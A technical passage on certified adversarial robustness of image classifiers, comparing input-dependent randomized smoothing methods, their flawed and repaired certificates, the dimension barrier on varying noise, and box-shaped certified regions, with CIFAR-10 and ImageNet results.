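Much of the lost accuracy comes from abstentions. When Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) raised the method's noise level from 0.12 to 1, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 47.2%. Wrong labels rose from 14.8% to 23.8%, and abstentions from 3.8% to 29.0%. Drawing more samples for the vote would avoid some of these abstentions, as would estimating the runner-up's probability separately instead of assuming it is $1-p_A$.

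The loss is also uneven across classes. Strong noise shrinks a region surrounded by other labels, because many noisy copies of an input land outside it. Súkeník and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment by Mohapatra and colleagues in which raising the noise level from 0.12 to 1 lowered accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%. Accuracy on ships was still 68% at the higher level.

### Choosing the noise for each input

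A single noise level is thus a compromise between images. Suppose two images both have $p_A=0.99$ at $\sigma=0.25$, which gives each a radius of 0.58. At $\sigma=1$, the first has $p_A=0.80$ and its radius rises to 0.84, while the second has $p_A=0.60$ and its radius falls to 0.25. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, computed the best noise level for each CIFAR-10 test image with one fixed base model and found that these levels varied widely.

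The obvious remedy is to search for the noise level that maximises the radius at the given input:

$$\sigma(x)=\arg\max_\sigma\ \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A(x,\sigma)\big).$$

Alfarra and colleagues tune the noise to each input by gradient ascent. They write the noise as $\sigma$ times a standard Gaussian vector so that they can differentiate the estimated radius with respect to $\sigma$, then adjust $\sigma$ in small steps. The search lowered $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

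The reported gains are large. Without retraining, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8%, and the average certified radius rose from 0.591 to 0.784. When training also used individual noise levels, certified accuracy at the same radius reached 50.4%. But these figures come from the formula for constant noise, with $\sigma(x)$ in place of $\sigma$.

### Why the tuned radius is not a guarantee

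Suppose the search selects $\sigma=1$ at an image $x$ and the formula gives a radius of 0.84. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of size 0.5 and submits only the altered image. The classifier has no access to $x$, so it runs the search again at $x+\delta$, where it may select $\sigma=0.25$. Cohen's proof compares noise of equal strength around the two points. It guarantees the same label if the classifier uses $\sigma=1$ at both, but not if it uses $\sigma=0.25$ at the altered image.

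Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane. The base classifier returns label 1 inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin and label 0 everywhere else. At the point $(50,0)$, more noise keeps increasing the calculated radius because hardly any samples land in the disc. At $\sigma=20$, only about one sample in 18,000 does, and the formula gives a radius of 77, so the supposedly certified ball contains the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts at $\sigma=0.25$ moves towards less noise, and almost every sample falls inside the disc. The smoothed classifier therefore returns 1 there, which contradicts the guarantee of label 0 made at $(50,0)$.

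The same example shows a problem with the search itself. If it starts at the origin with a noise level above about 0.85, most samples land outside the disc, so the majority label is 0. More noise then increases that majority, and the search returns a wrong label with an ever larger radius. Súkeník and colleagues point out that the calculated radius usually has no maximum, because under strong enough noise most samples get whichever label covers most of the space. The number of search steps then implicitly limits the noise level.

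The first version of Alfarra and colleagues' method had this gap, and so did *Insta-RS* by Chen, Kong and colleagues (2021), which tries a series of noise levels from several starting points and keeps the one with the largest radius. Súkeník and colleagues call both methods' results scientifically invalid. Their example, which they concede is somewhat extreme, doesn't show that any particular published radius is wrong. But a certified radius needs a proof, and these radii had none. In a revised version, Alfarra and colleagues state that the standard certificate does not apply to their classifier, and they add a repair.

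### Storing earlier answers

The formula remains valid if the noise is constant throughout the ball being certified. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2021) achieve this by dividing the input space into regions, each with its own noise level, and shrinking every certified ball until it fits inside one region. Their method creates and stores the regions as test inputs arrive.

The revised method of Alfarra and colleagues stores every input it has processed, along with its label and certified ball. It then treats a new input in one of three ways:

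- If its ball overlaps only balls with the same label, the method stores it unchanged.
- If the input lies inside an older ball with a different label, it receives the older label, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the older one.
- If the input lies outside an older ball with a different label but their balls overlap, it keeps its label and its ball shrinks until they no longer overlap.

Stored balls with different labels then cannot overlap, but the answers depend on the order in which the inputs arrive. In the counterexample, if $(50,0)$ arrives first, the method stores its ball of radius 77, and the origin then receives the wrong label, 0. If the origin arrives first, with $\sigma=0.2$ and a radius of 0.90, it correctly receives label 1, and the ball around $(50,0)$ shrinks to radius 49.1.

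An attacker who can influence the order of the inputs can exploit this. Súkeník and colleagues argue that a fair evaluation would have to report the worst result over all orderings of the test set. In their example, a camera that controls entry to a building could never restart, because an attack prepared against the previous session might then succeed. Two phones with the same classifier would also have to share their memories, or a guarantee from one would not hold on the other. Sun and colleagues add that storing regions prevents the classifier from processing inputs in parallel.

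A more basic problem with the memory that Alfarra and colleagues use is that the guarantee for $x$ takes effect only after the classifier has processed $x$. In a typical attack the classifier receives only $x+\delta$, so there may be no stored ball nearby, and the label then depends on the noise level the search selects for $x+\delta$.

Alfarra and colleagues report that they never found overlapping balls with different labels, so the repair did not change any radius. This is weak evidence that the radii are right, because test images are far apart. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd method that classifies with very little noise and assigns every image a radius of 4 or 5. They estimate that these balls would not overlap on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images either, so the method would pass the same check and beat every published result.

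### Why small changes in noise matter in high dimension

Instead of storing answers, one could try to correct the formula to account for the change in noise. Súkeník and colleagues derived this correction and found that it allows the noise to vary very little.

Let $\sigma_0$ be the noise level at $x$ and $\sigma_1$ the level at $x+\delta$. In the worst case, label B again covers the points whose probability grows most in the move from $x$ to $x+\delta$. With equal noise levels the boundary of this region is flat. With unequal levels it is a sphere. If $\sigma_1<\sigma_0$, the region of B is a ball with its centre at

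$$x+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2}\,\delta ,$$

and if $\sigma_1>\sigma_0$, it is everything outside a ball. At $\sigma_1=0.95\,\sigma_0$, the centre is about ten times as far from $x$ as the perturbed point. As the two levels approach each other, the centre moves off to infinity and the boundary flattens into that of a half-space.

A nearly unanimous vote at one noise level does not guarantee the same winner at a level 10% lower, even when the image is unperturbed. In the $d=3072$ dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise at level $\sigma$ almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. At a noise level of 0.5, the length is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At 0.45, it is about 24.9. Suppose the base classifier returns B within a distance of 26.3 from $x$ and A beyond it. Then A wins more than 99.99% of the vote at a noise level of 0.5, but B wins by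 a similar margin at 0.45.

The noise on a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from the same bell curve. Their spread gives the noise level to within about 1.3%, so a base classifier can in principle respond to the noise level itself. It could not do this in one dimension, because a single number barely indicates whether the curve has width 0.5 or 0.45. The more coordinates an image has, the smaller the difference in noise level that the classifier can detect.

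Theorem 2.4 of Súkeník and colleagues turns this into a limit. For $\sigma_1<\sigma_0$, knowing $p_A$ at $x$ can't guarantee the label at the other point, however close it is, if

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}+1-\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}<\frac{2\ln(1-p_A)}{d}.$$

When the two noise levels are close, this means that $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ must be at least roughly $1-\sqrt{-\ln(1-p_A)/d}$. Quadrupling the number of coordinates $d$ halves the permitted change. A similar condition limits increases in noise. The table gives the smallest ratio that the theorem does not rule out.

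| Dataset | Coordinates | $p_A=0.9$ | $p_A=0.99$ | $p_A=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

On ImageNet, the noise level can fall by only about 0.6% within the certified region, even for an input with $p_A=0.999$. The drop from 1 to 0.25 in the earlier example is not possible on any of these datasets.

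These ratios are necessary but not sufficient, because the distance between the two points uses up part of the same margin. For noise levels that are close together, a normal approximation to the worst case gives

$$R\approx\sigma_0\sqrt{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)^2-2d\,\Big(\ln\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\Big)^2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma_0=0.5$ and $p_A=0.999$, the radius with constant noise is 1.55. If the noise level at the perturbed point may be 1% lower, the radius falls to about 1.49. It is 1.33 at 2% lower, 0.98 at 3%, and zero at 4%. The true limit is therefore slightly stricter than the 0.953 in the table.

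The search methods do not guarantee that the noise levels stay within such margins. In most of their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues estimate each gradient from a single noisy copy, so the selected level depends partly on chance and on the starting point. In *Insta-RS*, a full step from one noise level to the next is a change of at least 3%, which is already too much for ImageNet. The method also takes smaller random steps, but it does not require the levels at nearby inputs to be close.

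Varying the noise can increase the radius only through a better choice of $\sigma_0$. Súkeník and colleagues prove that for the same $\sigma_0$ and $p_A$, their radius with varying noise is never larger than the constant-noise radius. The adversary can still use the flat boundary from Cohen's proof, and the ball can't give a larger radius. Varying the noise therefore helps only if the benefit of a better $\sigma_0$ at $x$ outweighs the loss from nearby changes in the noise.

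Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the relative difference in noise level between two typical test images must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ as the number of pixels grows. Their estimate takes into account both that larger images are further apart, which gives the noise level more distance over which to change, and that they need higher noise levels to reach proportionally larger radii.

The barrier applies to proofs that use nothing about the base classifier except its vote at $x$. A real network may not respond to the noise level as the worst case requires, but a proof would have to establish this for that network. Theorem 2.4 also does not restrict locally constant noise, because $\sigma_1=\sigma_0$ throughout the certified region. Sun and colleagues prove that the formula holds in this case and say that they avoid the barrier by using a different style of proof, based on how fast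 the vote can change. The equal noise levels are enough to avoid it, since the classifier there is identical to one with constant noise.

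## Which smoothing certificates allow the noise to vary?

A sound certificate for input-dependent smoothing has to account for the noise level at the perturbed point $x+\delta$, because the attacker can influence it. One approach is to limit how much the noise level can change between $x$ and $x+\delta$, which gives a smaller radius. Another is to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the noise level.

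### Noise that changes slowly

Súkeník and colleagues, who proved that the noise can hardly vary in high dimension, also worked out what remains possible within that limit. They require

$$|\ln\sigma(x)-\ln\sigma(x')|\le r\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs, where $r$ is a small rate. At $r=0.01$, the noise levels at two images a distance of 1 apart differ by at most about 1%. If the noise level is $\sigma_0$ at $x$, then at distance $a$ from $x$ it lies between $\sigma_0e^{-ra}$ and $\sigma_0e^{ra}$.

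Let $\xi(a,\sigma_1)$ be the largest share of the vote that a competing label could have at distance $a$ if the noise level there is $\sigma_1$, given the leading-class probability $p_A$ at $x$. Since the worst-case region is a ball or everything outside one, the noncentral chi-squared distribution gives this share. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that moving $\sigma_1$ further from $\sigma_0$, in either direction, never rescues a certificate that has already failed. It is therefore enough to test the two extreme levels at each distance. By Theorem 3.2, the certified radius is the largest $R$ for which

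$$\xi(R,\sigma_0e^{-rR})<\tfrac12\quad\text{and}\quad\xi(R,\sigma_0e^{rR})<\tfrac12 .$$

Their program steps through a fine grid of distances and stops at the first one that fails.

The normal approximation for noise levels that are close together turns this test into a formula. Setting $\ln(\sigma_1/\sigma_0)=\pm rR$ and solving for $R$ gives

$$R\approx\frac{\sigma_0\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt{1+2d\,r^2\sigma_0^2}} .$$

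The numerator is the radius for constant noise, and the denominator is the factor by which letting the noise vary reduces that radius. This factor grows with the noise level, because stronger noise certifies larger radii and the noise can change more across a larger ball. The table gives the share of the constant-noise radius that remains at $r=0.01$ under this approximation.

| Dataset | Coordinates | $\sigma_0=0.12$ | $\sigma_0=0.25$ | $\sigma_0=0.5$ |
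|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 99.6% | 98% | 93% |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 80% | 54% | 30% |

On CIFAR-10 the drawback is small, but the noise level can vary only a little. For the noise level to rise from 0.25 to 1 at this rate, two images would have to be $\ln 4/0.01\approx139$ apart, and the most distant possible pair, an all-black and an all-white image, is only 55 apart.

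The noise function also has to obey the limit everywhere, which rules out a search at each input. Súkeník and colleagues use the distance to the training images instead:

$$\sigma(x)=\sigma_b\exp\big(r\,(\bar D_k(x)-m)\big),$$

where $\sigma_b$ is a base noise level, $\bar D_k(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest training images, and $m$ is a constant that keeps the typical level near $\sigma_b$. Moving $x$ by some distance changes $\bar D_k$ by at most that distance, so the function respects the rate $r$. The reasoning behind it is that an isolated image probably lies far from the decision boundary and tolerates more noise, whereas dense clusters of images tend to pull the boundary close to them. In the experiments $k$ was 20, and on CIFAR-10 $m$ was 5. With $r=0.01$, an image at an average distance of 15 from its neighbours gets about 10% more noise than one at 5.

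With base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, this design certified more than constant noise did at the same base level. At higher levels it was generally worse, as expected from the growing penalty. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not change significantly. On CIFAR-10 with a base level of 0.25, it averaged 78.0% with varying noise and 79.2% with constant noise over eight runs, and the standard deviation among the runs with varying noise was 1.3 points. The differences in accuracy between classes also stayed about the same.

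Some of the gain at low noise levels probably has little to do with adapting the noise to the image. The average noise level was about 5% above the base level, and a constant level raised by that much would also certify larger radii. Súkeník and colleagues concede that the average radius would then be about the same as with varying noise. Varying the noise would still make the certified accuracy curve drop less abruptly at its end, because the maximum radius differs between images. In their 2022 survey, Anderson and colleagues saw no notable improvement over constant noise.

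The method did improve both the certified radii and the accuracy on an artificial dataset in the plane. Súkeník and colleagues suspect that a noise function based on distance suits that dataset's geometry better than it suits images. A better distance measure might help, but it would not remove the limit on $r$.

A numerical problem also prevents the method from being used on ImageNet. When $\sigma_1$ is very close to $\sigma_0$, the worst-case ball becomes enormous, and standard routines for the chi-squared distribution fail on such large arguments. For short distances, the program therefore replaces $\sigma_1$ with a value somewhat further from $\sigma_0$. This substitution is safe by Theorem 3.1, but it did not make the calculation stable on images as large as ImageNet's.

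### A neural network that sets the noise

A neighbour-based rule gives only a crude estimate of how much noise an image can tolerate, and a trained network might do better. In *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*, Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson use a network to compute $\sigma(x)$. They limit how quickly $\sigma$ can change by requiring $|\sigma(x)-\sigma(x')|\le\Lambda\|x-x'\|_2$, and they keep it from falling below some $\sigma_{\min}$. They also average the base classifier's scores over the noise instead of counting votes, and mix a tiny constant into the scores to keep each one between $p_{\min}$ and $1-p_{\min}$.

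Let $g_A(x)$ and $g_B(x)$ be the average scores of the winning label and the runner-up. Theorem 2 states that $\Phi^{-1}(g_A(x))$ changes at a rate of at most

$$L=\frac{1+2\Lambda K}{\sigma_{\min}},\qquad K=\frac{q\,f_d(q)}{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\min}))},$$

and the same holds for every other label. Here $f_d$ is the density of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, $q$ is the value it exceeds with probability $p_{\min}$, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The 1 comes from the shift in the centre of the noise and the term with $K$ from the change in its width. Since the winner's value can fall at rate $L$ while the runner-up's rises at the same rate, Theorem 3 gives the certified radius

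$$R=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(g_A(x))-\Phi^{-1}(g_B(x))}{2L}.$$

With constant noise, $\Lambda$ is zero and this is the usual formula.

Bergstrom and colleagues leave open how $K$ behaves as the dimension $d$ grows, but it can be approximated. A chi-squared variable with many degrees of freedom $d$ is nearly normal, with mean $d$ and variance $2d$. At a probability of one half, $q$ is therefore close to $d$, the density there is close to $1/\sqrt{4\pi d}$, and $K$ is about $\sqrt{d/2}$. This gives a $K$ of about 20 for MNIST, 39 for CIFAR-10 and 314 for ImageNet. A very small $p_{\min}$ makes $K$ slightly larger.

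The certified radius therefore still shrinks as the dimension grows. In the formula for slowly varying noise, the slope of the noise level at $x$ is at most about $r\sigma_0$, so the radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+2d\Lambda^2}$ with $\Lambda=r\sigma_0$. Here the factor is about $1+\Lambda\sqrt{2d}$. Both factors depend on $\Lambda\sqrt{2d}$, and they differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. The second is larger because the proof adds two worst cases, one for the shift and one for the change in width, that no single base classifier can produce together.

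Bergstrom and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a small base classifier that was 98% accurate. They set $\sigma_{\min}=0.65$ and $p_{\min}=10^{-7}$ and constrained the noise network to $\Lambda=0.5$. In a plot of radii up to 3, they report that the method's certified accuracy matched that of constant noise at 0.25 and 0.5 for small radii and at 1 for large radii. Running time was about 9.3 milliseconds per image with or without the noise network. They say that, to their knowledge, this is the first radius to outperform standard smoothing without stored inputs.

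These settings do not seem compatible with the reported curve. For $d=784$ and $p_{\min}=10^{-7}$, $K$ is about 21.6, which gives

$$L\approx\frac{1+2\times0.5\times21.6}{0.65}\approx35 .$$

The scores lie between $10^{-7}$ and $1-10^{-7}$, so the difference in the numerator of $R$ is at most $2\times5.2=10.4$. No certified radius can therefore exceed $10.4/(2\times35)\approx0.15$. The tighter formula of Súkeník and colleagues would raise this limit only to about 0.17.

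A possible explanation is that the trained network was much flatter than its constraint required. The training objective penalizes the weights, and a radius calculated from the network's actual slope would be valid. But the slope would have to be tiny. To certify a radius of 2 for an image with the highest possible score, $\Lambda$ could be at most about 0.016. If the two scores were 0.999 and 0.001, the limit would be about 0.0001, which would make the noise practically constant. Bergstrom and colleagues do not report their network's slope.

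The experiment also lacks the most informative baseline, a constant noise level of 0.65. Because $L$ contains $\sigma_{\min}$ and not $\sigma(x)$, noise above 0.65 can increase an image's certified radius only by widening the gap between the two scores, and strong noise usually narrows it. A constant level of 0.65 lies between the tested levels of 0.5 and 1 and might do well at both small and large radii. Without that comparison, the curve is weak evidence that varying the noise helped.

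### Certifying the choice of noise level

Sun and colleagues avoid the price of variation by keeping the noise constant within each certified ball. Their Theorem 4.1 says that if $\sigma(x)$ does not change within distance $R_\sigma$ of $x$, and the usual formula gives a radius $R_c$ at that noise level, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within

$$R=\min(R_\sigma,R_c).$$

The dimension barrier does not apply when noise levels are equal, and the level can jump from 0.25 to 1 outside the ball without affecting the certificate.

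Using the theorem still requires proving that the noise level stays the same. Memory-based methods stored regions to do this. Sun and colleagues instead treat choosing the noise level as a classification task, with labels such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and apply ordinary randomized smoothing to it. A selector network classifies noisy copies of the image, and the level with the most votes is chosen. The selector's noise level is always 1, so the constant-noise certificate applies to its vote and gives $R_\sigma$. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using the chosen noise level.

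Suppose 90% of the selector's votes go to 0.5. Its certified radius is $R_\sigma=1\times1.28=1.28$. If the classifier then returns "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies at that level, $R_c=0.5\times2.33=1.16$, and the final radius is 1.16. An attacker who submits only $x+\delta$, with $\delta$ shorter than 1.16, cannot make the selector choose another level, so the classifier behaves as if its noise were fixed at 0.5. If only 60% of the selector's votes go to 0.5, $R_\sigma$ is 0.25 and so is the final radius. That may be far too cautious, because the classifier might return "cat" at all three levels, yet the certificate counts every possible change of noise level as a possible change of label.

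Both votes rely on random samples, so either bound can be wrong. Theorem 4.2 adds the two error rates, which is valid even if the errors are correlated. To keep the total at 0.001, Sun and colleagues allow 0.0005 for each. With 100,000 samples, a noise level of 1 and an estimated $p_A$ of 0.99, this stricter limit reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877. They also checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

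To train the selector, they calculate each training image's certified radius $R_i$ at every candidate noise level $i$. Picking the wrong level matters more for some images than for others. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice reduces the radius from 1.6 to 0, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it reduces the radius by only 0.1. The training target for level $i$ is therefore a weight proportional to $e^{R_i}$, which gives weights of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14 in the first case and 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 in the second. Another training term rewards the selector for giving the same answer on different noisy copies of an image, which increases $R_\sigma$. They then fine-tune the classifier at the noise levels that the selector chooses.

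The base classifier has to work at several noise levels, so Sun and colleagues use denoised smoothing. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2023 that this works with existing models. A single diffusion model works at every noise level because it learns to remove noise of any strength.

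### Letting the level change as long as the label does not

An earlier method, from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023), also uses a fixed list of noise levels but has no selector. It starts with the highest level and accepts that level's answer if one label gets more than half the votes. Otherwise it tries the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

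Suppose that at a noise level of 1, "cat" gets 45% of the votes and "dog" 20%, with the rest spread thinly over other labels. No label has a majority, so the cascade moves to a noise level of 0.5, where "cat" wins with 95%. The ordinary radius there is $0.5\times1.64=0.82$. A perturbation could also make the cascade return the wrong answer by giving "dog" a majority at the higher noise level, which would end the cascade there. To raise the share of "dog" from 20% to 50%, a perturbation must be at least $1\times\Phi^{-1}(0.8)=0.84$ long. The certified radius is the smaller of the two numbers, 0.82. If "dog" had 40% at the higher level, the certified radius would be only 0.25.

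In general, if the cascade stops at level $\sigma_k$ with label $A$, Theorem 3.1 of Jeong and Shin gives

$$R=\min\Big\{\sigma_k\Phi^{-1}(p_A),\ \min_{j>k,\ c\neq A}\sigma_j\Phi^{-1}(1-p_{j,c})\Big\},$$

where $p_{j,c}$ is the share of label $c$ at the higher level $\sigma_j$. A perturbation may well give "cat" a majority at the higher level. The cascade would then stop earlier, with a different noise level but the same label, and the certificate permits this. Changes of level are therefore harmless here as long as the levels agree on the label, whereas the method of Sun and colleagues loses radius near every such change.

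The cascade stops at the first majority it finds, even if a lower noise level would give a larger radius. If "cat" has 55% of the votes at a noise level of 1, the radius is at most 0.13, even if 99% at a level of 0.25 would have given 0.58. Sun and colleagues criticise this bias towards strong noise. A wrong majority at a high level also stops the cascade before lower levels can correct it. On CIFAR-10, a fixed noise level of 1 produced no majority on 43.8% of the images and a wrong majority on 7.6%. The cascade reduced the share with no majority to 5.0% but raised the share with a wrong majority to 14.5%.

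Jeong and Shin address confident mistakes by fine-tuning the denoiser. When two noisy copies of a training image both lead to the same wrong label, the training pushes the outputs apart. The aim is for no label to get a majority in these cases, so that the cascade continues to a lower noise level.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu and colleagues, 2024) adapts to the image differently. Sun and colleagues describe it as a two-stage method for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations that divides a fixed noise budget between the stages, and say it does not extend to $\ell_2$. According to Bergstrom and colleagues, it uses a learned mask and does not explicitly vary the noise distribution, so it does not choose a noise level for each input.

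### What one system gains over a fixed level

Sun and colleagues compared their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, with fixed noise and with the cascade (labeled Multiscale in the tables). All certificates used 10,000 samples. The first table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at several radii.

| Method | Noise levels | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, off the shelf | 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
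| | 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 |
| | 1 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 4.89 |
| Dual, off the shelf | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 68.34 | 41.28 | 29.01 | 12.73 | 3.54 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 5.31 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 6.65 |

Fine-tuned Dual smoothing certifies more images than Multiscale at every radius shown except zero. At a radius of 0.5 it leads by 6 percentage points, which Sun and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 15.6%. However, a fixed noise level of 0.5 without fine-tuning certifies more images than fine-tuned Dual smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.25. When both methods use the same off-the-shelf classifier, Dual smoothing certifies fewer images than the best fixed level at all five radii.

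The results on ImageNet, with two candidate levels, are similar.

| Method | Noise levels | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, off the shelf | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| | 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, off the shelf | 0.5, 1 | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 0.5, 1 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 0.5, 1 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

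Fine-tuned Dual smoothing again beats Multiscale at intermediate radii, but it is 8 points behind at a radius of 2.0. A fixed noise level of 0.5 beats both methods at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

A perfect selector with an unlimited certificate would do at least as well as every fixed level at every radius, because it would give each image its largest radius. The shortfall must therefore come from the selector, which sometimes picks the wrong level and sometimes has a smaller radius than the classifier. These two problems are linked, because the training term that stabilises the selector's vote also makes it less accurate. Adding a fourth candidate level of 0.75 lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 41.28% to 35.03% with the off-the-shelf classifier.

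Using fewer candidate noise levels worked better. With only 0.25 and 0.5 as candidates, the same classifier was 78.37% accurate on unperturbed images, 5 points above fixed noise at 0.5, and its certified accuracy stayed within 3 points of the fixed-noise result at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. This is perhaps the most useful trade-off in these experiments, though it certifies nothing at radii of 1.75 or more.

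Jeong and Shin object to judging such systems against the best fixed noise level at each radius. No classifier produces the curve that joins those best values, because running one would require knowing beforehand which noise level suits each image. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to a comparison with a real classifier that uses one fixed level, such as 0.5.

Their own experiments, on a different base classifier, show that the benefit depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, the classifier with fixed noise at 1 was 30.6% accurate on unperturbed images and 12.6% accurate at a radius of 2.0, while the fine-tuned cascade over three noise levels reached 72.5% and 14.1%. The cascade's mean certified radius was 0.775, or 0.752 without fine-tuning, compared with 0.703 for the best fixed level. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned cascade's mean certified radius was 0.645, while fixed noise at 0.5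 gave 0.646 with an off-the-shelf classifier and 0.664 with the fine-tuned denoiser.

These systems can certify large radii while losing less accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, fixed noise at 0.25 or 0.5 certifies no image at a radius of 2.0, and fixed noise at 1 is less than 50% accurate on unperturbed images. Fine-tuned Dual smoothing is 70.53% accurate on unperturbed images and certifies 6.65% at a radius of 2.0. This advantage depends partly on the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, no image can have a certified radius above 1.6 at a noise level of 0.5. Certifying a radius of 2.0 at that level would take a unanimous vote of about 220,000 samples, which is possible but requires much more computation.

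A fixed noise level is therefore the better choice when the relevant perturbation size is known, and it also requires less computation. On one graphics card, certifying an image took an average of 14.07 seconds with fixed noise, 20.21 with Multiscale and 22.58 with Dual smoothing. Multiscale's time depends on how many levels it has to try, and three levels take 42.21 seconds. Training also requires more computation. For ImageNet, calculating the radii used to train the selector took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards. A system that covers a range of radii makes more sense when the threat is uncertain, or when different users of one classifier need different guarantees.

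### Routing between expert models

Within a certified ball the selector always returns the same answer, so Theorem 4.2 does not require the same base classifier at every noise level. Sun and colleagues use this to turn the selector into a router. One expert handles images sent to a noise level of 0.25 and another those sent to 1, and the final radius is still the smaller of the router's and the chosen expert's. When they replaced both experts with stronger ones, the combined system improved. Switching to a better expert requires retraining only the router, a fairly small network.

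Cascades work poorly with separately trained classifiers. When Jeong and Shin combined classifiers trained separately for each noise level, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images was 70.7% with one training method and 57.6% with another, compared with 80.5% when the levels shared a denoiser. They attribute the loss to inconsistent predictions, since a wrong majority at a high noise level overrides a correct one at a lower level. A router uses only the selected expert, so disagreement from the other experts does not affect the prediction.

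The expert networks need not use randomized smoothing either. An earlier system by Mueller and colleagues (2021) routed images between a standard network and a robust one and certified the router with a deterministic verifier, but its design allowed only two networks. Sun and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a smoothed router that chooses among several networks with deterministic certificates. The total error rate would come from the router alone, and the radius could not exceed the one the verifier proves for the chosen network.

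## Does the certified region have to be a ball?

Nearly all the certificates so far cover a ball, which allows equally large changes in every direction. A ball can leave out many larger changes that don't affect the label. Suppose a linear classifier has two labels and two features, and its score lead at some input is 1. Changing the first feature by one unit shifts the lead by 10, and changing the second by one unit shifts it by 0.1. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is $1/(10+0.1)\approx0.099$, yet the second feature alone can move by 10 before the label changes.

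A box gives each feature its own limit, $|\delta_i|\le a_i$. The label holds inside the box as long as $10a_1+0.1a_2\le1$. The area, $4a_1a_2$, is largest when the two terms are equal, so $a_1=0.05$ and $a_2=5$. This box has an area of 1, about 25 times that of the square with half-width 0.099. However, it lets the first feature move only half as far as the square does, so the square gives a better guarantee against an attacker who can change only that feature.

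With $d$ features, weights $w_i$ and a lead of $m$, the largest box has half-widths

$$a_i=\frac{m}{d\,|w_i|},$$

so each feature can use up an equal share of the lead. The geometric mean of these half-widths exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ radius by a factor equal to the arithmetic mean of the $|w_i|$ divided by their geometric mean. Here that factor is 5.05. The gain therefore depends on how unequal the weights are, and a single feature with zero weight makes the box infinitely large.

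### Searching for the largest box

Deep networks have no such formula. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, search for the largest-volume box in which a network's predicted label provably stays the same. They use bound propagation with a separate input interval for each pixel. At every hidden unit, they calculate an interval bound and a linear bound and keep the tighter one.

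Bisection can find a single perturbation size but not 784 separate widths. Since the bounds are differentiable functions of the widths, Liu and colleagues use gradient descent to solve

$$\min_a\ -\sum_j\log a_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline f_y(a)-\overline f_i(a)\ge\text{a small constant, for every } i\neq y .$$

Here $\underline f_y$ and $\overline f_i$ are the same score bounds as in adaptive certified training. The optimization uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces each constraint with a penalty and adjusts the penalties after every round. If the result still breaks a constraint slightly, the whole box is shrunk by 1% at a time until the proof succeeds. The final box is therefore valid, though it may not be the largest possible.

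The table gives averages over test images for networks with three hidden layers. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and adversarial training used a threshold of 0.1.

| Dataset | Training | Half-width of the cube | Geometric mean half-width of the box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (300 units per layer) | ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| | adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
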